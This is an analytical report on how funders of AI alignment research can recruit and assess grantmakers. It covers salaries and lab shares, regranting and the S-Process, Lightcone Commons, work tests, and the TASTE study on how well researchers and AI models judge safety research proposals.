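A funder can collect better evidence by asking everyone who declines an offer what salary, if any, would have changed their mind. The answers may be unreliable, because some people in a field with altruistic aims may not like to admit that money mattered, and others may cite pay because it is politer than criticising the job. Reopening one or two negotiations at a much higher salary would test whether pay was the obstacle, and would cost less than raising the whole scale.

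### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, for Anthropic in November 2025. He had joined full-time in 2019 and eventually led a team that studied how soon very powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He was a researcher and not primarily a grantmaker, so his departure is weak evidence of why grantmakers leave.

Carlsmith wrote that working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He was going to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the written specification of how it should behave, and he thought his background suited him especially well to that work. He also wanted to see frontier development up close after years of writing about it, and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. Pay was not among his reasons.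 He was not sure he had made the right choice.

He agreed that it was a real concern that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, but decided that the particular work there was better for him. A funder who argues for spreading talent more widely may not win over even a candidate who largely agrees.

Open Philanthropy had given Carlsmith a lot of what researchers value, including years to pursue hard questions and support for his independent writing, but it couldn't give him a direct part in shaping a frontier model. Funders can't match that with money, but they could make sure programme managers spend time with lab researchers and see how their grantees' methods work in practice.

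### Whether Anthropic's listing will help

Anthropic's stock market listing may make some of its staff rich enough to ignore a difference in salary. For someone with $5 million after tax, the $450,000 given up over four years would equal 9% of that wealth. Carlsmith named flexibility in future career choices as one reason to keep his shares.

But he also mentioned being able to fund his own projects. A wealthy alignment researcher can pay for their own research, start an organisation or become a donor, and may see little reason to judge proposals for someone else. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that SpaceX's listing had created 4,400 new millionaires. This suggests how many people a listing can enrich, but the estimate doesn't cover whether they then look for lower-paid jobs.

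A rise in the share price can also make leaving more expensive. Suppose an employee received a $600,000 four-year grant when the shares were worth a fifth of their present price. Each remaining year of the grant now brings shares worth $750,000, on top of salary. The best candidates are therefore people who have already received most of their shares, especially those who have been at the company for four years or longer. A funder could start talking to them this winter but shouldn't expect many to move until the limits on selling stock end in spring 2027.

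### Grantmakers who own lab shares

Recruiting these people creates much the same conflict of interest as borrowing a researcher from a lab. Suppose a new programme manager keeps $5 million of Anthropic shares. If one of her grantees published a finding that lowered the share price by 1%, she would lose $50,000, about a sixth of her salary. Few grants would have an effect that large, but applicants who work on Anthropic's failings would have good reason to wonder whether her shares affected her decisions. She might also gain from a grant that embarrassed a rival lab.

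A commenter asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking Anthropic shares while helping to decide how Claude should behave. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now because they could fund donations, give him security and freedom, and help his family. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, and said he might give up his shares later.

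Another Anthropic employee replied that his own shares hardly affected his decisions. He thought his friends and colleagues influenced him far more, and said he would want Anthropic to succeed even without shares, because his colleagues would donate much of their wealth to causes he supports. Someone answered that people don't notice everything that sways them. Both points are reasonable, so selling the shares probably removes only part of the conflict. A former lab employee still has friends at the lab, and a funder whose main donor is heavily invested in AI has a similar problem even if its staff own no shares.

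Family holdings can be harder to deal with. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that selling or giving away all her shares would make little difference, because he still couldn't claim to be impartial about a company his wife helped to run. His job at Carnegie gave him no authority over grants. Muehlhauser resigned from Anthropic's board because the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy.

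These were personal arrangements, but a funder that plans to recruit from labs needs a general rule. It could require programme managers to disclose all holdings in AI companies, including a spouse's and any shares pledged to charity. They would also have to sell or donate their own holdings within a few months of being free to do so. Until then, someone else should decide on grants for work to test, criticise or regulate a lab they hold shares in, or its competitors. The rule could exempt broad index funds, which most people with a pension own. Publishing the rule would let grant applicants judge whether they will get a fair hearing.

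Requiring candidates to sell their shares will put some off, since they can face a large tax bill and will give up future gains. Letting them donate the shares reduces the tax, but they still give up those gains. Disclosure might be enough for a programme manager who funds only mathematical theory, but the funder should insist on a sale if the manager decides which groups test frontier models, even if it loses a good candidate.

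### Hiring away from grantees

Funders also compete for staff with the organisations they support. In *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions*, Sharp wrote in December 2026 that funders and the social impact teams at AI labs are looking for people with skills learned at nonprofits, and will pay far more than those nonprofits could. A nonprofit that depends on a funder is badly placed to complain when the funder hires its staff.

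Alignment funders don't always pay more than the nonprofits they might hire from. The top salaries at METR and Transluce are more than 50% above the top of Coefficient's late-2025 technical scale, so a researcher at either organisation would probably take a pay cut to become a grantmaker. Training programmes, small charities and young research groups with less money are at greater risk of losing staff to a funder. At least two of Coefficient's recent technical hires, MacDermott and Robertson, came from nonprofits.

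Such a move can still do good if the person achieves more as a grantmaker. But the funder should subtract what the nonprofit loses, which may be a lot if the recruit is its founder or one of only two people there who can supervise research. The funder can reduce this loss by agreeing a long handover and paying for the search for a successor.

Funders have some reason to pay grantmakers less than people with similar skills earn at grantee organisations, because a job at a large funder is usually more secure, carries prestige and doesn't involve asking anyone for money. But a funder that can't fill its posts may have to pay more, and it should then also let grantees budget for higher salaries. If a group of ten researchers needed an extra $50,000 each to keep its staff, its grant would grow by $500,000 a year, more than the cost of raising four programme managers' salaries to $400,000. A funder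 planning a large pay rise should include the extra grant money in the estimate it shows its donors.

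## Moving researchers into grantmaking

A funder could match a lab's salary and still fail to hire an alignment researcher. Programme managers spend little time on any one question, publish almost nothing under their own names, and regularly have to turn people down. A funder has to persuade researchers that the job is worth these drawbacks, or find ways to use their judgment while they continue doing research.

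### Why researchers stay put

Hazell wants more people to become grantmakers, but he also listed what he disliked about the job. For researchers, the lack of depth probably matters most. He suspects that people drawn to AI safety tend to love developing their own detailed views. A grantmaker can do this in perhaps one or two areas, and has to defer to others on much of the rest.

Researchers who become grantmakers also lose visible credit. A good paper earns its author the respect of people who have never met them, whereas most of a grantmaker's peers never find out who was behind an excellent grant. Hazell says grantmakers do get some status, because people know they influence what the field works on. But that status probably ends when they leave the job, and someone who returns to research after three years may have little to show the next employer.

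Hazell also found it hard to say no to people who were passionate about an idea, especially when the real reason was that nobody had time to look into it properly. A researcher who has spent years in a small field will have to refuse some friends or former co-authors. Even routine emails take effort, because people can read more into a clumsy sentence from someone who controls money than the writer intended. Fewer applicants tried to fool Hazell than he had expected.

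Mendel gave up more than most when he joined Coefficient from the nonprofit Apollo Research. He had spent most of his time on speculative mathematical theory, working and sleeping at random hours and mostly following his own interests. As a grantmaker he had a team, a manager and a lot to get done, and he didn't expect to put his name on any papers any time soon. After a year, he wrote that he was really enjoying the job, more than he had expected. This is encouraging because he says he had been about as typical a researcher as there is. But he was recruiting when he wrote it, and a researcher who hated the job would probably have left without writing about it.

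Hazell took his own grantmaking job because he had finished graduate school, his savings were running out, he liked the people at Coefficient, and no other AI safety job was open to him at the time. He concluded only afterwards that the work was unusually influential. An established researcher with a salary and a half-finished project faces none of these pressures, so a funder that recruits graduates easily may still struggle to attract their supervisors.

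Funders can reduce some of the losses. They can give a researcher a narrow portfolio instead of the whole field, let them sign published explanations of their grants, and leave one day a week free for research. The research day takes up a fifth of the person's grantmaking time, but that is a good trade if the post would otherwise stay empty.

### One researcher against eighty

The usual argument for moving is that researchers may achieve more by directing money than by doing their own research. Hazell suggests that researchers estimate what they could achieve by spending $10 million to $30 million in a year, subtract what would have happened anyway, and compare the result with a year of their own work.

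Suppose the budget is $20 million and a year of one researcher's time costs $250,000, so the budget pays for 80 researcher-years. If the grantmaker's own research is about as valuable as that of the average person they fund, they do more good by moving as long as they improve the value of those 80 years by more than 1/80, or 1.25%. More generally, moving does more good if *g* × *N* is greater than *R*, where *g* is the proportional improvement, *N* is the number of researcher-years the budget buys, and *R* is the value of the person's own year of research, measured in average researcher-years.

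| Value of the person's own research year | Improvement needed on $20 million | Improvement needed on $47 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 average researcher-year | 1.25% | 0.5% |
| 5 average researcher-years | 6.25% | 2.7% |
| 20 average researcher-years | 25% | 11% |

The right-hand column uses the average amount that each of Coefficient's technical investigators moved in 2025. The argument is popular with recruiters because the threshold in the top row looks very easy to beat, but it depends on several assumptions, and small changes to them matter. If computing power and overheads bring the cost of a researcher-year to $500,000, the budget buys 40 researcher-years and the threshold doubles to 2.5%. It doubles again, to 5%, if the newcomer spends the first six months learning the job.

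A bigger problem is that somebody else might have spent the money well. The improvement should be measured against what the funder would have done without this person, which depends on whether it would have left the post empty. Mendel told applicants that if they turned down an offer, the most likely result was one fewer hire. He invited those who found this persuasive to ask Coefficient to tell them if it had enough good candidates, so that they could withdraw with no hard feelings. Any funder that uses this argument should extend the same invitation.

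Suppose an empty post delays $20 million in grants by a year, and the money loses 10% of its value as a result. A grantmaker who gets all of it out on time gains the equivalent of eight researcher-years, even with average judgment. If colleagues would have granted three-quarters of it on time anyway, the gain falls to two researcher-years. That is still more than an ordinary researcher would contribute in a year, but less than someone five times as productive would.

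Nobody knows how much alignment researchers differ in output. If a few of them produce most of the ideas that others build on, the bottom row of the table may describe the people a funder most wants, and a 25% improvement would be hard to achieve. But some researchers are better at choosing questions than at answering them, and they lose the least by moving. A funder might find them among supervisors whose students' projects turn out well but whose own papers are unremarkable.

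Leverage also multiplies mistakes. A grantmaker whose choices are 1.25% worse than the alternative loses the value of one researcher-year, on top of the year of research they gave up. No funder can measure a difference that small, so a candidate may never learn whether their choices are better or worse than the alternative. The calculation is more convincing for someone who can point to a large improvement, such as opening up an area that nobody else at the funder understands.

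One of Mendel's colleagues says that Mendel obviously had far more impact on alignment theory and on the study of models' internal workings as a grantmaker than he would have had through his own research. The colleague's reason is that Mendel funded dozens of projects by capable people, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If that is right, those researcher-years were new to the field and the usual discounts hardly apply. But the colleague was supporting a recruitment post, and nobody has checked what the researchers would have done without the grants.

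Most of the evidence comes from people with ties to funders. A former Coefficient employee wrote the 80,000 Hours career review, and Hazell was moving from one funder to another when he wrote. Some of their remarks go against their own interests, though. Favaloro found that few excellent grants were ready to fund, which implies that a new grantmaker would have to add value mostly by creating projects, the part of the job Hazell found hardest. Hazell thinks that most people in AI safety should not become grantmakers, and that founding a very ambitious organisation is probably even more neglected than grantmaking. He calls the choice close for someone who could either found one or take a senior job at a funder.

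A researcher with an offer can replace some of these guesses by asking the funder what happened to the budget the last time it failed to fill a similar post. If colleagues distributed the money within a few months, the case for moving depends almost entirely on the researcher having better judgment than they do. If the money is still unspent, even a merely competent grantmaker would help.

### Ways to try the work

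Direct hire is the most demanding route for a researcher, who has to give up their job before finding out whether they can tolerate the new one. The funder also has to commit after seeing little more than the application process. A candidate's willingness to take that risk is useful evidence that they want the work, but direct hire selects for this willingness as much as for judgment.

The fellowships that MATS runs with Coefficient's technical team let researchers and the funder learn more before committing. Fellows work in the San Francisco Bay Area as junior grantmakers. They process incoming proposals, help lead grant investigations and write them up with a mentor. They may also draft part of a request for proposals, which usually involves a long literature review and interviews with outside experts. They can also scope a possible new organisation by judging how important and neglected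 the problem is and how much progress funding could bring, then pitch the work to people who might do it. MATS promises fellows about as much freedom as a new grantmaker on the team would have.

By the end of the fellowship, a mentor has read the fellow's reasoning on real cases and seen how they behave with grant applicants. Fellowship applicants need clear communication, judgment and initiative. For generalists, relevant papers, technical education and experience at a safety organisation matter slightly less. The fellowship suits people early in their careers, since the head of a research group is unlikely to move across the country to become a junior grantmaker. Supervising fellows also leaves mentors less time for grants.

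The participants in *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven* want a separate grantmaking fellowship because the work is hard to learn outside a funder. One adds that it is hard to develop the skill while being tested on it for a job. Fellows would read a funder's internal documents, help mentors with daily work and learn to write requests for proposals. The participant who had thought most about the idea was also trying to get into grantmaking.

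MATS and Coefficient already offer something close to this on the technical side, so a new fellowship would help most at funders that have nothing similar. It would do little for a funder that mainly lacks experienced people to manage junior staff.

Small-grant programmes give people more decisions to learn from. At the Long-Term Future Fund, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported paying out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. They accepted 37% of applications, which implies a total of roughly 870. If the report's six authors had split these evenly, each would have made about nine decisions a month. After a year at that rate, a grantmaker would have a long record for a future employer to examine, and many of the projects would already have finished. The record would be weaker evidence of whether they could be trusted with a $20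 million grant to one organisation.

Researchers can work as grantmakers alongside their research. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports on 18 grants worth $982,469 in total. The alignment researchers Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger helped write it, and the fund had also taken on Luisa Rodriguez as a guest manager for two months. Hubinger did not become a full-time grantmaker and now leads alignment science at Anthropic. A funder that sees such programmes only as a way to recruit staff may be disappointed, although it still gets the researchers' judgment while they are there.

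Programmes that rely on outside evaluators can also lack the expertise to assess some applications. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Alexander, 2025) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander's grant programme funded 42 of 654 applications. Alexander rejected some promising ideas because the programme couldn't evaluate them deeply enough for him to feel comfortable funding them, and others because they involved complicated conflicts of interest.

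### Regranting for people who won't leave

A researcher with a regranting budget can fund a promising project without changing jobs or seeking a committee's approval. A single regrantor can provide most of a project's funding. In 2025 the training and research organisation Apart Research raised $135,000 to continue operating through Manifund, a platform that hosts such budgets. Richard Ngo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, gave $100,000 of it, and three other regrantors gave $15,000 between them. In a short published explanation, Ngo said that a culture of hands-on experimentation was probably the best way to do AI safety outreach.

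Regranting is a fairly cheap way for a funder to compare possible recruits. Giving ten researchers $300,000 each to regrant would cost $3 million, or 2% of a $150 million portfolio. After a year, the funder could read what each had funded and why, and learn whom they notice and how well they explain their decisions. It would learn less about how they handle a long negotiation or a failing grantee, because a regrantor can avoid both by giving no more money.

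The obvious danger is that regrantors give money to their friends with nobody checking. Young (2026) worries in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that AI safety is returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022. That year, the Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave many people outside the fund budgets for grants before the exchange collapsed. Young sets aside the fraud at FTX and asks readers to name the most harmful grants and the mistakes behind them.

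He also wants a way for people in the field to report bad behaviour. In reply, Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen proposed an "AI safety court" to settle allegations on behalf of the field's institutions. The lack of such a system matters more when many regrantors make grants separately, because each may miss warnings about an applicant that programme managers in the same office could share. A funder can reduce this risk by checking every recipient centrally before it pays, and by requiring regrantors to disclose friendships and not to fund anyone they live or work with.

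### Part-time evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses part-time evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, on a larger scale. In the second half of 2023, six of them advised Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous, in a main track and two smaller tracks on fairness and freedom. Those named included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

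Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It works roughly like this:

1. Applicants normally seek a speculation grant, an advance from someone with a small discretionary budget. Those who get one enter the round, and recommenders can let in others.
2. Every recommender skims all the applications, and at least one investigates each of them.
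3. For each application they evaluate, recommenders write a note and draw a marginal value function, a curve that describes how much good an extra dollar would do as the project's funding rises.
4. An algorithm takes turns among the recommenders, each time giving some of one person's share to whichever project that person values most at that point.
5. The recommenders discuss the results, change their curves and run the simulation again. The funders decide how much to rely on each recommender and make the final adjustments.

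Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to allocate. She thinks project A would do ten units of good per $1,000 for the first $100,000 and four per $1,000 after that, while project B would do six throughout. The algorithm gives A $100,000 and B $200,000. If she later decides that A could use its first $200,000 at the higher rate, A gets $200,000 and B gets $100,000, and nobody has to renegotiate the whole list.

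Because each recommender has a share of the money, a project can get funding when one of them is enthusiastic and the rest are indifferent. This should help unusual alignment research, which a committee might reject because most of its members don't understand it. However, it also lets one persuasive but mistaken recommender fund a bad project.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and helped build software for the S-Process. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he announced a platform that opens a similar process to more donors and pays evaluators better.

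Each evaluator on the platform ranks projects in the order they would fund them, with each project funded up to the point where the next becomes a better use of money. Donors can rank projects too, or rank evaluators and let them choose. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the amount they both want to give in proportion to their budgets. If one with $10 million wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another with $5 million wants to give it up to $150,000, the first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000. Every donor must approve their final allocation before the round can close, and nobody can veto another donor's grant.

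Habryka estimates that a donor who already trusts an evaluator needs two or three hours, a donor choosing among unfamiliar evaluators needs about ten, and a donor picking projects without an evaluator needs about 50. Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 each quarter, but they can ignore applications outside their expertise and don't have to attend meetings. Lightcone's staff first rate each application from one to five stars. A commenter asked how much these ratings would influence funding, which is a reasonable worry if busy evaluators start with the highest-rated applications.

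Evaluators receive 2% of the money donors allocate to them, so someone allocated $10 million earns $200,000. Lightcone Commons says that at the volumes it expects, the pay won't quite match industry salaries but will beat almost anything else in the nonprofit sector. On a $20 million round, the evaluators' share would be at most $400,000. Split equally among seven evaluators, that is about $57,000 each, or more than $700 an hour if they did only the minimum work. With four such rounds a year, each would earn about $229,000, or less if more evaluators joined.

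This fee avoids one problem with paying grantmakers by volume, because evaluators earn nothing extra for approving a particular weak application. They do earn more when donors trust them with more money, which rewards clear explanations and good judgment that donors can recognise, but also rewards telling donors what they like to hear. An evaluator who believes that money stops being useful after the first $3 million loses income by saying so.

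A donor pays 5% in total, including the platform's own 3% fee, although Lightcone reduces both fees for large donors. At the full rate, a donor giving $5.7 million would pay about $287,000, the top starting salary Coefficient advertised for a senior technical grantmaker in late 2025. A donor who gives less than $5.7 million and wants expert judgment would usually pay less through the platform than by hiring. An established funder can also join and bring its own staff as evaluators.

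The first round took applications until 23 August 2026 and aimed to announce its recommendations by 23 October. Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million. His tentative list of contributions came to about $24 million:

- $10 million from Tallinn, if others gave another $10 million
- About $5 million from Moskovitz
- At least $5 million from two anonymous donors
- About $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund
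- About $300,000 from two individuals

Lightcone Commons has since decided the round's grants and published a report on them. Recipients were generally due to be paid about a month after the decision, so it is too early to judge the choices by the projects' results.

About three-fifths of the expected money came from Tallinn and Moskovitz, who already give through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient. At this stage the platform mostly gives existing donors another set of advisers. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he joined as an evaluator after taking part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times. The other evaluators Habryka named for the round were himself, Soares, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, the fund manager Caleb Parikh and the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand. None of them is known mainly for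 running alignment experiments on current models. Habryka hoped to recruit people who are, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Rohin Shah, who leads a safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, but neither had agreed.

Several evaluators also run organisations that depend on grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund's staff took part in a round their fund was contributing to. Lightcone waived its fees on that contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One commenter approved but pointed out that the larger conflict of interest is in deciding where the money goes. In such a small field, a platform that excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant would have few knowledgeable evaluators left. It can instead publish these connections and let donors decide which evaluators to trust.

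Muehlhauser objects that rounds like these respond to applications and seldom create organisations. Lightcone has tried to leave room for active grantmaking by letting evaluators recommend groups that never applied and letting donors give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 of that round's support refills the person's budget.

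A 2% fee still pays more per hour for assessing applications than for creating organisations. Using the earlier illustrative figures, it comes to about $208 an hour for spending 12 weeks creating a $5 million organisation, and $1,500 an hour for spending one week assessing a $3 million renewal. A part-time evaluator with 30 hours a quarter couldn't create an organisation anyway. Muehlhauser is probably right that such rounds won't replace programme managers who start organisations, but they could take over much of the application reading, which is well suited to researchers who refuse to leave research.

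The rounds could also help with recruitment. Participating donors can see evaluators' rankings by default, and many evaluators also explain their reasoning and argue with each other. Habryka asks only that new donors have a substantial probability of giving at least $50,000. A funder could join for little more than the cost of a small grant, see how a dozen potential programme managers think, and approach the best of them.

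### People leaving the labs

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Staff who follow his advice will need other work, and a programme manager's job lets them stay close to the research. They would know which alignment methods labs use and which ones fail when a model gets larger.

So far few people seem to have made this move. None of the four people who joined Coefficient's technical team in the first half of 2026 came from a permanent research job at a frontier lab. The closest was Ewart, whose Anthropic fellowship was temporary. Ngo went from OpenAI to regranting, but he does it part-time and his work at OpenAI was on policy. Eric Neyman left theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to look for good giving opportunities in policy and advocacy. Carlsmith went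 the other way, from a funder to a lab.

More lab staff may leave. Some may have stayed because they thought they could do more for safety on the inside, and Bengio's appeal targets that belief. But people who leave over safety may want to speak publicly about what they saw, campaign for regulation or do independent research, and a funder that expects discretion from its staff offers none of these. They will also get offers from nonprofits such as LawZero, which Bengio founded.

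The crash in lab valuations that Chen asks about could make far more people available, but funders would probably have less money to hire them at that point.

Former lab researchers bring complications besides any shares they keep in the lab. They may know that an applicant's proposed experiment has already failed at a lab, but be unable to say so without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Their opinions of former colleagues will affect how they read applications from the same lab's alumni. Someone who left in anger may be too harsh on work the lab supports.

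Critics will also notice these hires. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement behind much of this funding has grown too close to AI companies. A funder would find it hard to answer him if all its technical staff came from Anthropic, but easier if it had one or two former lab researchers on a mixed team.

A funder that wants to act on Bengio's appeal could do so before it has a vacancy by offering people who have just left a lab a regranting budget and a few months' pay while they decide what to do next. Some will return to research, but the funder will still have had their advice on where to put its money. Those who enjoy the work will be much easier to recruit than people who have never tried it.

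## Testing candidates' judgment and setting the hiring bar

If a candidate has managed a regranting budget for a year, a funder can examine many of their decisions. Most candidates have no such record, so the funder has to estimate their judgment from an application form, a few hours of sample work and some conversations. It also has to decide how good a candidate must be before hiring them is better than leaving the post empty.

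### Coefficient Giving's technical round

Applicants for the technical grantmaking posts that Coefficient Giving advertised in late 2025 sent a CV and answered written questions. Coefficient Giving used a single form for all three levels of seniority. It planned to tell candidates which level it was considering them for when it invited them to a work test, a sample of the job's real tasks.

| Stage | Planned timing | What it involved |
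|---|---|---|
| Application | Deadline of 24 November, though the round stayed open a week longer | CV and written answers |
| Work test | Invitations in mid-December, answers due by early to mid-January | Six to eight hours, paid |
| Interviews | Late January to early February | Remote by default |
| Offers | February | |

The timetable gave people with jobs several weeks, including the Christmas holidays, to find a free day for the test, but a candidate with an offer from a frontier lab would have had to keep the lab waiting for up to three months. Coefficient warned that it could not give feedback in the early stages, even on work tests, so a candidate could spend eight hours on one and never learn what had gone wrong.

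Most employers interview people after reading their CVs, but Coefficient Giving usually sets a work test next, as its recruiting lead, Phil Zealley, explains in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026). Recruiters write the test with managers from the hiring team, and they grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Zealley thinks a good answer often reveals more than an impressive CV or a strong interview. Some candidates withdraw once they see the test because they realise they don't want that kind of work, and he is glad when this happens early. This should be especially useful with researchers, many of whom have never seen what a grantmaker does all day.

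The method is slow. Zealley says a test might take a candidate five hours and grading a full round might take a week. Coefficient is trying to combine stages and have fewer people meet each candidate, but it would still sometimes lose someone over time constraints rather than hire without good information. Zealley gives no figures on whether people who did well in the tests went on to make better grants.

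Coefficient also searches for people who would not think to apply. It contacts candidates directly, pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a successful one, and has reviewed more than 2,500 general expressions of interest.

The rejection email in the comments on Muehlhauser's post gives some idea of how Coefficient assessed candidates in its May 2026 round, which was mainly for generalists. The best project proposals identified something plausibly important, neglected and tractable, and backed a creative idea with sound reasoning. In the short assignment, Coefficient looked for calibrated reasoning, meaning confidence that matches how often a person is right. It also looked for comfort with expected value and trade-offs, and for clear, dense writing.

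These are reasonable things to want, but they also describe how Coefficient's own staff write. Someone who has read a lot of its published work can easily copy the style, while a mathematician with excellent taste may not know that anyone expects it. A funder can reduce this advantage by sending every candidate a good example of a grant write-up before the test.

### Why research taste is hard to test

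Research taste is hard to test by comparing a candidate's past choices with how the projects turned out. An alignment project can take two years, and its influence on other people's work may take several more to appear. Even then, researchers may disagree about whether the project mattered.

Candidates who have made grants before may be unable to discuss their best ones, since grantmakers keep much of their reasoning private and some successes are too sensitive to describe. The funder's own archive is more useful, but funders usually find out what happened to the projects they supported and hear little about the ones they refused. Old cases can therefore show that a candidate would have funded a project that failed, but they rarely show that a candidate would have rejected one that succeeded.

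Without known outcomes, assessors fall back on their own opinions. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. These scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and were judging ideas rather than job candidates, but an assessor marking a candidate's memo on what to fund faces much the same temptation. If everyone on the team favours experiments on current models, they could give a good theorist a low mark and treat that mark as evidence of poor taste.

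### How often safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far assessors can trust their own marks. It tests whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals, which first required finding out how much experienced people agree about those proposals.

The study started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's research fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted them, then wrote 135 new proposals to answer a selection of these questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

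Baig and colleagues then checked how often each researcher preferred the same proposal as the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. Random choice would produce 50% agreement.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

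Discussion did not make the researchers more likely to agree with outsiders overall. It raised agreement only where they felt strongly confident, and the 68% figure comes from just 65 comparisons.

To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. Partly by comparing scores from different people, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The figure is 83% if they count only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but that covers just 50 of the 92.

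The 77% therefore applies to cases that at least one person found easy, and grantmakers spend much of their time on harder ones. On the other hand, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and sometimes judged work outside their specialism, so programme managers who investigate a proposal for a week might agree more often.

In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements arose because people had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Another 21% arose because they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In 17%, the cause was a researcher misreading the proposal, and in 9%, a researcher not knowing about relevant earlier work.

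Disagreeing with one assessor about one proposal is therefore very weak evidence about a candidate's judgment. The funder should mark preferences only where several assessors independently and confidently agreed, and elsewhere assess the candidate's reasons. It should also ask candidates how sure they are, because confidence was informative in this study.

### Whether AI models can do the reading

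If models could judge proposals well, a funder might need fewer programme managers. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, matching the researchers' answers on 60% of the 92 pairs, about nine more pairs than expected from guessing. All the other models scored within the range that chance could explain, with the lowest at about 41%.

Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs that came from different questions, where this mattered less, Fable 5 scored 69%, which is one reason Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

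A commenter on a summary of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their answers, while the models had not. A co-author agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. Another reader thought both sides had too little time, and noted that Fable 5 had apparently worked without web search.

AI models may be better at designing a study than at choosing what to study. In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This weakness matters most to a funder because a programme manager's job is largely to choose questions.

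LLMs can also be inconsistent judges. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes in how researchers set up the task can produce very different verdicts. A funder could refuse a grant applicant because of how someone on its staff happened to phrase an instruction to the model.

In Evans's study, general-purpose models agreed only weakly with experts, but a small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the leading models by up to 27% and was nearly as consistent as human peer reviewers. A large funder could train a similar model on its archive of past decisions. The model would probably learn the staff's prejudices along with their skill, and would be least reliable on ideas unlike anything in the archive.

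For now, models are better suited to checking proposals than to ranking them. Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work caused about a third of the disagreements in the TASTE discussions. A model can search for earlier work, point out where a reviewer has misunderstood the plan and flag possible problems in the budget, leaving the programme manager to decide whether the research is worth doing. A funder that uses a model to compare two proposals should run the comparison in both orders and discard the result if it changes.

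### What selection tests can predict

Psychologists judge a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett and colleagues estimated this correlation at about 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on a common scale.

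These averages come from many occupations, most of which have better measures of performance than grantmaking does. They support Coefficient's use of work tests but are no reason to prefer a test to a well-designed interview. The easiest improvement for many funders would be to write down their interview questions and agree in advance on what a good answer contains.

The closest evidence on research taste comes from the MATS training programme, which had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. Language models screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and graded the rest on their materials. Some applicants who reached the final stage then evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a written exercise. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 people with whether mentors later listed them as applicants to accept.

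If someone picked one listed and one unlisted applicant at random, the listed applicant would have the higher taste score about 63% of the time. A score based on research, technical and soft skills did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should work better than either alone.

| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Share that mentors listed |
|---|---|---|
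| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
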